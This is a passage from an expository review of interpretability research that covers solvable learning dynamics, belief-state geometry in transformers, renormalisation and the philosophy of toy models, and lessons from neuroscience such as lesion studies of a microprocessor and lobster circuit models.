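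| **Scaling of parameters** | The Reynolds number, which predicts turbulence | Rules for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width | Rules for every training setting |
| **Universality** | Different materials behave alike near a critical point | Different architectures learn similar representations | An agreed measure of similarity |

Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. They consider interpretability largely qualitative so far, because meaning is hard to express in equations. Learning mechanics could make interpretability's assumptions precise, such as the assumption that features are directions, and explain how circuits form in training. Interpretability would in turn supply phenomena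 for learning mechanics to explain.

Some of this exchange has already happened. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition uses sine and cosine waves, which led theorists to ask why training favours them. Research on induction heads led to the eight-parameter transformer.

### A network with two weights

The simplest solvable network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the right answer is s times the input, and the inputs have a variance of 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small training steps, the weights change as follows:

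- da/dt = b(s − ab)
- db/dt = a(s − ab)

Weights that start equal stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, which is then a², we get

du/dt = 2a · da/dt = 2u(s − u).

When u is close to zero, its growth rate is close to zero too. Growth speeds up as u increases and slows down again as u approaches s, so learning follows an S-curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Here u₀ is the starting value. If u₀ is 0.001, a strong pattern with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1 develop like this:

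| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong pattern (s = 4)** | 0.001 | 1.71 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| **Weak pattern (s = 1)** | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

When the network has finished learning the strong pattern, it has learned only 5% of the weak one. This order depends on the network having two layers. A network with a single weight w follows dw/dt = s − w, where s is the pattern's strength, so if w starts at zero, the network takes the same time to learn half of a weak pattern as half of a strong one.

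In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that the two-weight equation also governs larger linear networks if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the initial weights line up with the task. The network then behaves like many separate two-weight networks, each learning one pattern that links inputs to outputs. In data about animals, for instance, the difference between birds and fish might be a stronger pattern than the difference between robins and canaries, so the network would learn it first.

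This helps explain why larger networks often learn simple functions before complex ones, and why their loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop. Kunin and colleagues found the same order in a non-linear network, which learned the strongest waves in its modular-addition data first. An induction head starts slowly for a similar reason, because its benefit also depends on the product of two parameters that begin at zero.

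A linear network can't compute XOR, and it gains nothing from superposition. In a non-linear network, patterns can also interfere with one another during learning. We also can't use the model to determine which patterns in ordinary text are strong. Even if we knew exactly the order in which a network learns patterns, we wouldn't know which heads or neurons would implement them, since any two weights whose product is s solve the task equally well.

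### Infinitely wide networks

The network learns strong patterns first only if its weights start small. For any starting weights, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Suppose a starts at 10, b starts at 0 and s is 1. Training then moves a only to 10.0005 and b to 0.1, so a² + b² stays close to 100. The gap s − u therefore shrinks at an almost constant relative rate, as it does in a single-weight network, and the network no longer learns strong patterns first.

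Theorists call this lazy learning, because the weights hardly move compared with their initial size. In rich learning, they change substantially.

The same distinction appears when the number of neurons, n, grows without limit. Suppose a network multiplies each of n activations by an output weight, adds the results, and divides the total by √n. If the activations and weights are about 1 in size, with random signs, the output is also about 1. To raise it by 1, training can move each output weight by just 1/√n in the helpful direction, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. As n grows, each weight moves less, and the hidden layer's response to any input stays almost the same. If the network divides by n instead, each weight has to move by about 1.

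Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a three-neuron network. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and turned towards those of the target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

Lazy networks are much easier to solve, but they form no new features, so researchers looking for learned circuits would find little in them and need theories of rich learning instead. The distinction also helps developers choose learning rates. Under ordinary scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, but it stays nearly constant under a scaling designed to keep learning rich, so developers can tune it on a small model and use the same rate in a large one.

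Many theorists believe that finite networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. Superposition is hard to fit with this hypothesis, because a network with unlimited neurons would have no shortage of dimensions. The order in which one takes limits can also matter. For instance, the guarantee for ARC's formulas applies only to networks that are wide enough for their depth.

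### Laws that researchers measured first

Training also follows regularities that nobody derived in advance. For example, when researchers train a network on all its data at once with learning rate η, the sharpness (the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most) typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there.

The value 2/η comes from a simple calculation. If the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 21, just above 2/η = 20, the factor is −1.1, so w overshoots zero by more each time. In a real network, the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which stops the sharpness from rising much further. Theorists can explain why the sharpness levels off, but not why it rises in realistic non-linear networks.

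The power laws for loss are less well understood. Superposition is one proposed explanation, but no theory reliably predicts their exponents from the data and architecture.

Evidence for universality is also mixed. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The evidence from internal representations is less clear. Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depended on how researchers measured similarity. Universal behaviour also doesn't guarantee a universal mechanism, because two networks can compute the same outputs with different circuits.

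### A fractal predicted in advance

A more specific prediction comes from computational mechanics, a theory developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The prediction concerns hidden Markov models, which are sources that move between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. To predict such a source as well as possible, an observer needs a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far.

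In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer represents these beliefs. Their main source has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 90% or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the new state's most likely token with probability 85%, and each of the other two tokens with probability 7.5%.

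An ideal observer first allows for a possible change of state, then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would emit the observed token, and finally rescales the results to add up to 1. In symbols, the belief η becomes ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries, where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving between states and emitting token x.

| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
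|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **A** | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| **A, A** | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| **A, B** | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| **B, A** | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. Longer sequences produce copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

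The transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Shai and colleagues trained it only to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to find the combination of final-layer activations that best matched the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared clearly, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02.

Regression on 64 dimensions might produce a desired shape by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

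A second source emits two random bits, then a 1 if exactly one of them was 1 and a 0 otherwise. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore kept information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. This representation was spread over the layers, and the regression recovered it only when all the layers were used together.

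The theory specifies what information an ideal predictor needs, but a network doesn't have to arrange that information in a triangle that linear regression can find. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-written transformer that solves the second task perfectly without doing so. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer needn't summarise the past, because attention can look up earlier tokens when needed. They therefore added a training objective that rewards a model for predicting its own next hidden state, and proved that a model that perfectly achieved both this and next-token prediction would form belief states.

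### Reading a belief and changing it

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer uses the fractal. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same trained network. Plain regression recovered the beliefs almost perfectly from the activations, but changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the output.

The reason lies in how regression chooses its weights. If we take the directions along which activations vary independently, the weight on each one is

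covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Plain regression sets λ to zero. A direction with a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of only 0.00001 then gets a weight of 10, although the network may never use it. If λ/n is 0.01, the weight falls to about 0.001, while a direction with a variance of 5 is almost unaffected. In the transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of plain regression's squared weight.

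Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and kept the one that gave the best control over the output. With this penalty, the error in reading beliefs was about 42 times larger than with plain regression, and the triangle was visibly distorted, but the error in steering predictions was about 110 times smaller. The directions it found were also fairly close to those from a method trained directly on the effects of interventions.

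The transformer therefore appears to use a representation of its beliefs, but that representation is less precise than the almost perfect fractal suggested. Cross-validation couldn't reveal this, because plain regression also predicted beliefs well on held-out sequences.

### How attention approximates the update

An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention layer processes all the tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how this constraint should affect the geometry of the transformer's representations. It assumes that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, calculated as if no other token had appeared.

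For the source in the table, the correction for the latest A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.517, and an A one step earlier raises it by 0.439. Adding both to the initial 0.333 gives 1.29, which is too large to be a probability, and the correct value is 0.975. The formula thus predicts a different fractal after attention, which the following MLP has to reshape.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both shapes in trained one-layer transformers. The theory also predicted how attention should fade with distance. The objection about regression applies less to these results, because they came from the directions along which activations vary most.

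### More complex sources

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tested networks on sources that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate one of them. Trained transformers and recurrent networks both represented the compact set of beliefs that the theory predicts, while untrained networks fitted it poorly. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and the word "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the beliefs.

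A realistic source would have far too many hidden states to give each its own dimension. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, showed how a network can avoid this problem. They ran five simple sources at once and combined their outputs into a single token, so nothing in the vocabulary revealed that there were five. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in total.

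After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations. The theory predicted 10 for separate beliefs about the sources and 135 for a joint belief. The parts for different sources were also nearly at right angles to each other. When random tokens sometimes replaced the real ones, separate beliefs no longer gave the best predictions, but networks still learned them first and used more dimensions later.

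This might explain why training would produce nearly decomposable networks. However, the experiment used sources that were separable by design, and it isn't clear how often the hidden causes of ordinary text are separable.

### Beliefs in natural text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) added a known hidden variable to text from the language model Gemma-2-2B. At every token, Jerpelea steered the model along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged on an imaginary ring. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone.

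Regression with a penalty on large weights recovered the ideal beliefs from the new transformer with an R² of 0.49. The R² was 0.41 for a control model whose training text jumped between all eight directions at random, so most of the fit didn't depend on learning the ring. The difference between the two models disappeared on text before the first change of direction, where having learned the ring can't help.

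The average activations for the eight states gave clearer evidence. Jerpelea looked for a circular pattern in them and compared all 2,520 possible orders of the states. The correct order fitted best, although the pattern explained only 38% of the variation between the averages.

In a model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one of two tests of whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Levinson writes in the main text that none of three random control groups passed, but in a table caption that one did.

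Steering gave weaker results, with only one candidate scoring better than the best control. That candidate seemed to represent grammatical person, and it had passed only one of the two prediction tests. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. So the prediction is well supported in small transformers trained on known sources, but not yet in language models.

### Renormalisation

In most circuit analyses, researchers discard many small effects without knowing their combined effect, as ARC did when it rounded the weights of its 432-parameter network. Physicists approach this kind of problem with renormalisation, a framework in which they remove detail one scale at a time and track how the remaining description changes.

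In a long row of small magnets, each magnet can point up or down and affects only its neighbours. If neighbouring magnets have a correlation of 0.8, magnets two places apart have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Removing every second magnet from the description therefore gives a new row of the same kind, with a correlation of 0.64 between neighbours. Repeating the step gives 0.41, then 0.17, then 0.03, so at a large enough scale the magnets are practically independent.

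Physicists call an interaction relevant if it grows under such steps and irrelevant if it shrinks. An irrelevant interaction that halves at each step is about 1,000 times weaker after ten steps, so a physicist can ignore it and estimate the resulting error. This also explains why materials that differ only in irrelevant interactions have the same large-scale description, which physicists call universality.

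*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing similar tools for neural networks. The tools would find the scales at which a network organises information, identify the features that matter at each scale, and test when an analyst can safely ignore finer detail. Ideally, they would also guarantee a limit on the effect of ignoring it.

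Greenspan and colleagues count diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, among the clearest examples of networks that work scale by scale. The early steps settle the overall composition, and later ones add texture and edges. Some interpretability tools also have an adjustable resolution. A small sparse autoencoder might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. But an analyst can choose a resolution finer or coarser than the one the network uses, and nobody yet has a general way to tell when this has happened.

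These examples resemble renormalisation but don't provide its guarantees. Greenspan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and say they don't claim modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense.

### Where the analogy strains

Removing every second magnet works because the magnets have an order and influence only their neighbours. The neurons in a layer have no such order, since renumbering them along with their weights doesn't change the network's output. Attention can also connect the first token of a text directly to the thousandth. Greenspan and colleagues list several possible scales for networks, including context length, noise level and the strength of statistical patterns, but researchers haven't agreed on which to use. A poor choice could turn a simple mechanism into a description in which every part affects every other.

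A second problem is that many solvable models assume random inputs with no structure, while text and images have structure at many levels, and a network's features depend on it. Simon and colleagues therefore want a theory of natural data as well as a theory of learning. Without a theory of data, physics may explain how a network learns a pattern but not which patterns it will learn.

Physical theories also tend to treat large variations as important and small ones as noise. Emneby and colleagues found a counterexample in Llama-2-7B when they looked for the direction that represents a person's year of birth. Of the directions they found by regression, the one that steered the model best had a variance of 3.83. Steering along the direction with the highest variance, 25,570, had little effect. Whether a detail matters depends on the question. For example, a safety researcher may care most about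 a feature that is almost never active.

Finally, physicists rely heavily on conserved quantities such as energy, and networks have some too. In the two-weight network, a² − b² stays constant during training with very small steps, because multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Simon and colleagues describe similar conservation laws for ReLU networks, normalisation layers and attention.

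But these laws are easily broken. With a step of size η and an error of e = s − ab, each update multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², and weight decay shrinks it further. The laws also describe the weights rather than the meaning of what the network computes, so knowing a² − b² helps us predict how the two weights will move but not understand what their product represents.

### When a false model can explain

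Theorists study infinitely wide networks and networks with only two weights, though no useful language model is either. Philosophers of science have long asked how models with such false assumptions can explain anything. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) distinguishes several reasons for using them. A scientist may simplify to make a calculation possible and plan to restore the details later, as theorists do when they correct an infinite-width result for finite networks. A minimalist model leaves details out permanently because they make no difference to the phenomenon. Scientists may also keep several incompatible models because each is useful for a different purpose.

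A minimalist model needs some evidence that the missing details make no difference. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) argue that much of a model's explanatory power comes from this evidence. One of their examples is a model of a fluid as particles hopping around a grid. Real molecules don't move this way, but the model reproduces the flow of real fluids, and physicists can show why the molecular details don't affect it, for example by using renormalisation. Nobody has an equivalent argument for most features of neural networks, and a model that produces a similar-looking graph is only weak evidence that the missing details don't matter.

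*Understanding (with) Toy Models* (Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, 2018) separates toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. The first kind can show how a phenomenon actually arises, while the second usually shows only how it might. Models of neural networks don't fit neatly into either group. The two-weight network follows the same training rule as a large network, and researchers know that rule exactly, but they can't yet derive the large network's behaviour from it. For language models, the two-weight network therefore mostly shows how a behaviour might arise.

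Researchers can test a simplified model by restoring the details it left out, one at a time. When Kunin and colleagues used non-linear neurons, the network still learned strong patterns first, so that result doesn't depend on linearity. The network no longer learns strong patterns first if its initial weights are large. The two-weight model can therefore help to explain the order of learning in some non-linear networks that start with small weights, but not in lazy ones.

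## Methods from neuroscience and biology

Biologists more often explain a single system by listing its parts, what each one does and how they interact, whereas physicists look for laws that hold across many networks. Circuits in language models are explanations of the biological kind. Ablation also comes from biology. Nineteenth-century physiologists used it to study the brain, so biologists have had much longer to learn when such methods mislead.

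### Decomposition and localisation

According to Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), two strategies guide much of this work. Decomposition divides what a system does into a few simpler operations and assumes that they interact very little. Localisation assigns each operation to a component, which may be spread over several places. In the indirect-object study, Wang and colleagues decomposed the task into the steps of a rule about discarding repeated names, and localised those steps in groups of attention heads.

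Assuming that the parts of a system interact little reduces the number of quantities needed to describe it. For example, suppose ten genes each come in two versions. Ten frequencies describe the whole population if organisms inherit the genes independently, but a biologist has to track all 1,024 possible combinations if the genes are linked. The same counts apply to ten neurons that are each either on or off.

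Researchers can work from the bottom up, by damaging or stimulating components to see what changes, but the results can mislead them. If removing a resistor makes a radio hum, it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to suppress humming. Researchers can also work from the top down, by guessing the operations and then looking for components that perform them. In 1842, the chemist Justus Liebig worked out a complete scheme of animal metabolism from the composition of food and waste, assuming that animals only break substances down. The scheme fitted his data, but the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed that animals also build complex substances. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on small networks and found many competing explanations with each.

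Both strategies have trouble with what Bechtel and Richardson call integrated systems, in which the organisation of the whole helps determine what each part does. Herbert Simon argued that evolution favours separable parts. In his analogy, a watchmaker who is interrupted loses little work if he builds watches from stable sub-assemblies, but loses all his work on a watch if he has to fit a thousand pieces together at once. But parts that start out separate can come to depend on one another. Mitochondria were once independent organisms, and biologists can't understand how they work now without considering the rest of the cell. The watchmaker argument is weaker still for neural networks, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights together and doesn't need parts that work on their own.

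Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a system is decomposable. Bechtel and Richardson recommend assuming that it is and seeing how well the resulting model predicts the system's behaviour. They think researchers often learn more from failures than from successes, because failures reveal interactions that nobody had considered.

### Systems that may defeat both strategies

Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in neuroscience use neither decomposition nor localisation. These explanations rely on the overall pattern of connections in the brain and on how activity changes over time. Silberstein and Chemero take the two strategies to define mechanistic explanation, so they conclude that philosophers must either widen the concept or accept that some good biological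 explanations aren't mechanistic.

The spread of a disease is a simple example of explanation by pattern. Researchers have used two properties of social networks to explain how fast diseases spread: people form tight clusters, yet a short chain of contacts links almost any two people. No single person has the function of making the disease spread quickly.

Defenders of mechanistic explanation reply that this definition is too narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), localisation is a useful starting assumption that researchers sometimes have to abandon, and the parts of a mechanism may be widely distributed. Models of connection patterns can also be part of a mechanistic explanation, because they describe how the parts are organised. Some critics respond that such a broad concept of mechanism is trivial.

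Burnston gives a more specific reply in *Getting over Atomism*. He accepts that complexity refutes "atomism", the view that each part's function can be described with little reference to the rest of the system. But he argues that a part may have different functions in different contexts, and that researchers can still decompose the system within each context. Induction heads fit this description. They predict the next token in repeated text, while in the indirect-object circuit they send later heads information about where a name occurred before.

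This reply keeps decomposition viable but narrows what an explanation covers. An explanation of what an attention head does on one kind of prompt applies to other prompts only if the context is relevantly similar, and nobody has a list of a language model's contexts. Mentioning the correct name twice, which seems a small change to a reader, made the published indirect-object circuit behave differently from GPT-2.

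### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods have found the right mechanism, because they don't know what the right mechanism is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers. They simulated the chip, tracking 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

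"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion experiment on a microprocessor, which involved forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each video game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **No game fails** | 1,565 | 45% |
| **One game fails** | 186 | 5% |
| **Two games fail** | 200 | 6% |
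| **All three games fail** | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose components, such as circuits that add binary digits, but someone who didn't know how the chip works might conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". One game may fail while the others run because only its start-up code uses a certain operation. A transistor with no effect during start-up may be essential later in the game or in another program.

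Other standard methods also produced patterns that looked meaningful:

- **Tuning.** Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed were not directly related to it.
- **Wiring.** An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, although all of them are physically the same.
- **Influence.** A statistical test of which regions predict activity in others found some real connections. In Pitfall, however, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on other storage units.
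- **Shared activity.** Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors in six components. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording could record everything and intervene anywhere, so a lack of data wasn't the problem. They suggest the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one.

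Interpretability researchers can often isolate an operation by choosing suitable prompts. Gurnee and colleagues did this in their study of line breaking by generating text with known line widths. Knowing what to search for is harder, since nobody designed a language model's circuits and no textbook lists them. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the wrong quantities.

The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording applied each method fairly naively, whereas a good laboratory would follow up a surprising lesion result with further experiments. A chip also has much less redundancy than a brain. Lesioning the chip made general components look specialised. Lesioning a trained network can also make important components look unimportant, because self-repair hides the effect of removing them.

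### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Even a correct explanation of one circuit may not apply to another that behaves the same way. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this by modelling a small group of neurons that produces a rhythm in the lobster's stomach. The neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order, first the pacemaker neurons, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY.

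The model has three neurons, one for each stage of the rhythm, and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. Prinz and colleagues used five versions each of two neurons and six versions of the third. They gave four synapses five possible strengths each and the other three synapses six each. The strengths ranged from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, combinations.

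About 4 million of these circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the normal range. These circuits included every combination of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters.

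Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter test. They picked three circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, whose features were all within 10% of the chosen circuit's. Most synapses still varied over the full range, but each speed required particular versions of the pacemaker neuron. Knowing the rhythm's speed therefore narrows down the possible pacemaker neurons but reveals very little about most of the synapses.

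So a value measured in an isolated part may be right only in combination with the rest of that circuit. The two-weight network from learning mechanics has the same property. If the right product is 4, weights of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1. Averaging the two pairs gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25. An average over several working systems can therefore describe a system that doesn't work.

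Here, each circuit could have one clear explanation that doesn't fit its neighbours, whereas Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations for a single network. Networks from different training runs on modular addition vary in a similar way. A list of the frequencies in one network would be wrong for another, but the more abstract description, that the network combines waves, holds for both.

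The simulations show which circuits are possible but not which ones lobsters have. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can determine this. Experiments do show variation between animals. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter for such circuits vary two- to sixfold. Crabs with different values of these properties all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes make their rhythms break down in ways that reveal the underlying differences.

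*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested how well each of 100 versions of a modified model tolerated further changes. The rhythm was more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties than to changes in the strength of their connections. Interpretability researchers could similarly take networks from different training runs that score equally well on ordinary inputs, then test them with unusual inputs or small changes to the weights. This might show which of the networks work differently.

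### From an observation to a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use the history of neuroscience to distinguish claims that researchers often confuse. One common mistake is to assume that a system uses all the information it represents. In people, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Likewise, Emneby and colleagues used regression on a small transformer to decode beliefs almost perfectly from directions that hardly affected the output. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and check that later stages change as expected.

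Even then, researchers may not know what the component does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once. Permanent damage to the region also disrupts singing, but the birds recover, which suggests the region isn't essential for producing the song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself contributes.

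Ablating a head can have the same side effect. Researchers could imitate the permanent lesion by ablating the head and briefly training the remaining weights. A quick recovery would suggest that the head wasn't essential, although the network might also have learned a new method. A more direct approach is to state in advance what operation the head performs, which later quantities altering the head should change, and which should stay the same.

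A list of components and their roles leaves out how the components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, a motor area on each side of the brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity on its own, the two sides might maintain it redundantly, or each might need the other.

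When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait ended. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and that the intact side restores the other. If the experimenters had silenced only one side, they might have thought it unnecessary, and silencing both wouldn't have shown them that one was enough.

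The same design is useful for attention heads. Comparing separate and joint ablations is what revealed that some function-vector heads work against others.

Hu and colleagues also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the other neurons still carry the information without it. If they find a pattern across many neurons, they should check whether a few of those neurons can explain the behaviour. Repeating the analysis on other networks can show which description is stable. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that span similar sets of directions.

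These principles help researchers work out which claim an experiment supports, but not how much evidence is enough. A patching effect of 5% might mean that the component plays a minor role, that other components can do the same job, or that the patching itself caused the effect. Researchers still have to design an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities.

### What complete access makes easier

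Experiments on artificial networks are much easier than experiments on animals. Researchers can read every weight and record every activation. Running the same input again gives essentially the same result, so they can attribute a change to their intervention, whereas in an animal it might come from a change in the animal's state or a shifted electrode. They can ablate one head without touching its neighbours, restore it afterwards, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts. They can also train new copies and save the weights at each stage. The mouse experiment took careful surgery, but the equivalent for two heads needs only four runs per prompt: one with both heads intact, one with each head ablated on its own, and one with both ablated.

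But Jonas and Kording had nearly all these advantages and still didn't get a useful explanation. Researchers with access to every component can't tell from that access alone which groups of components belong together or which behaviour would separate them. The number of possible experiments also grows too fast for them to try every one, even on a circuit as small as the one for indirect objects. A precise intervention can still have misleading effects. Geng and colleagues found that ablating a circuit's surroundings changed which circuit looked better.

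Researchers have no correct explanation of a trained language model to check their results against. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems with known workings before relying on them elsewhere. Miller and colleagues tested circuit searches this way, using transformers compiled with Tracr. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a trained network may be far less tidy than a compiled program.

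### Is there one right way to divide a network?

All of this work assumes that the network contains something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this assumption explicit in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They call this conjecture the "principle of explanatory optimism" and consider it a precondition for the field's success.

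The conjecture could be true of some networks or behaviours and false of others. The modular-addition circuit supports it, since a few lines of trigonometry explain most of what the network does. The 432-parameter network is a harder case because ARC could explain only a few of its neurons. A better description may exist, so this doesn't refute the conjecture. But if researchers can explain every failure this way, no result can count against the conjecture. It needs a limit on how long or complicated an explanation can be and still be understandable to people.

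In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the related assumption that a network has one natural set of parts. They object to Sharkey and colleagues' use of the metaphor "carving neural networks at their joints". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the real mechanism. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple event when explaining memory but a complicated process when explaining ion channels. Williams and colleagues therefore want to judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, a position known as explanatory pluralism.

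Two descriptions of the same mechanism can be compatible. For example, researchers described the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku both as a set of features and as a curve. An engineer who wanted to block the mechanism and a theorist who wanted to know why it uses six dimensions could reasonably choose different descriptions.

Pluralism still rules out some descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the choice of behaviour to explain depends on people's interests, but the system's causal structure limits which explanations of that behaviour are right. By that standard, Drori's pruned circuit for a nonsense rule is not an acceptable account of the intact network.

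People can also accept pluralism and still be optimistic, since a network might have several understandable descriptions. The disagreement matters most when two decompositions predict different results for the same intervention, as the helix and heuristics accounts of arithmetic in language models may do. If both accounts predict the same answers after every change to the activations, researchers can use whichever is more convenient. Otherwise, at least one is wrong about that model, though it may still be useful for other purposes.
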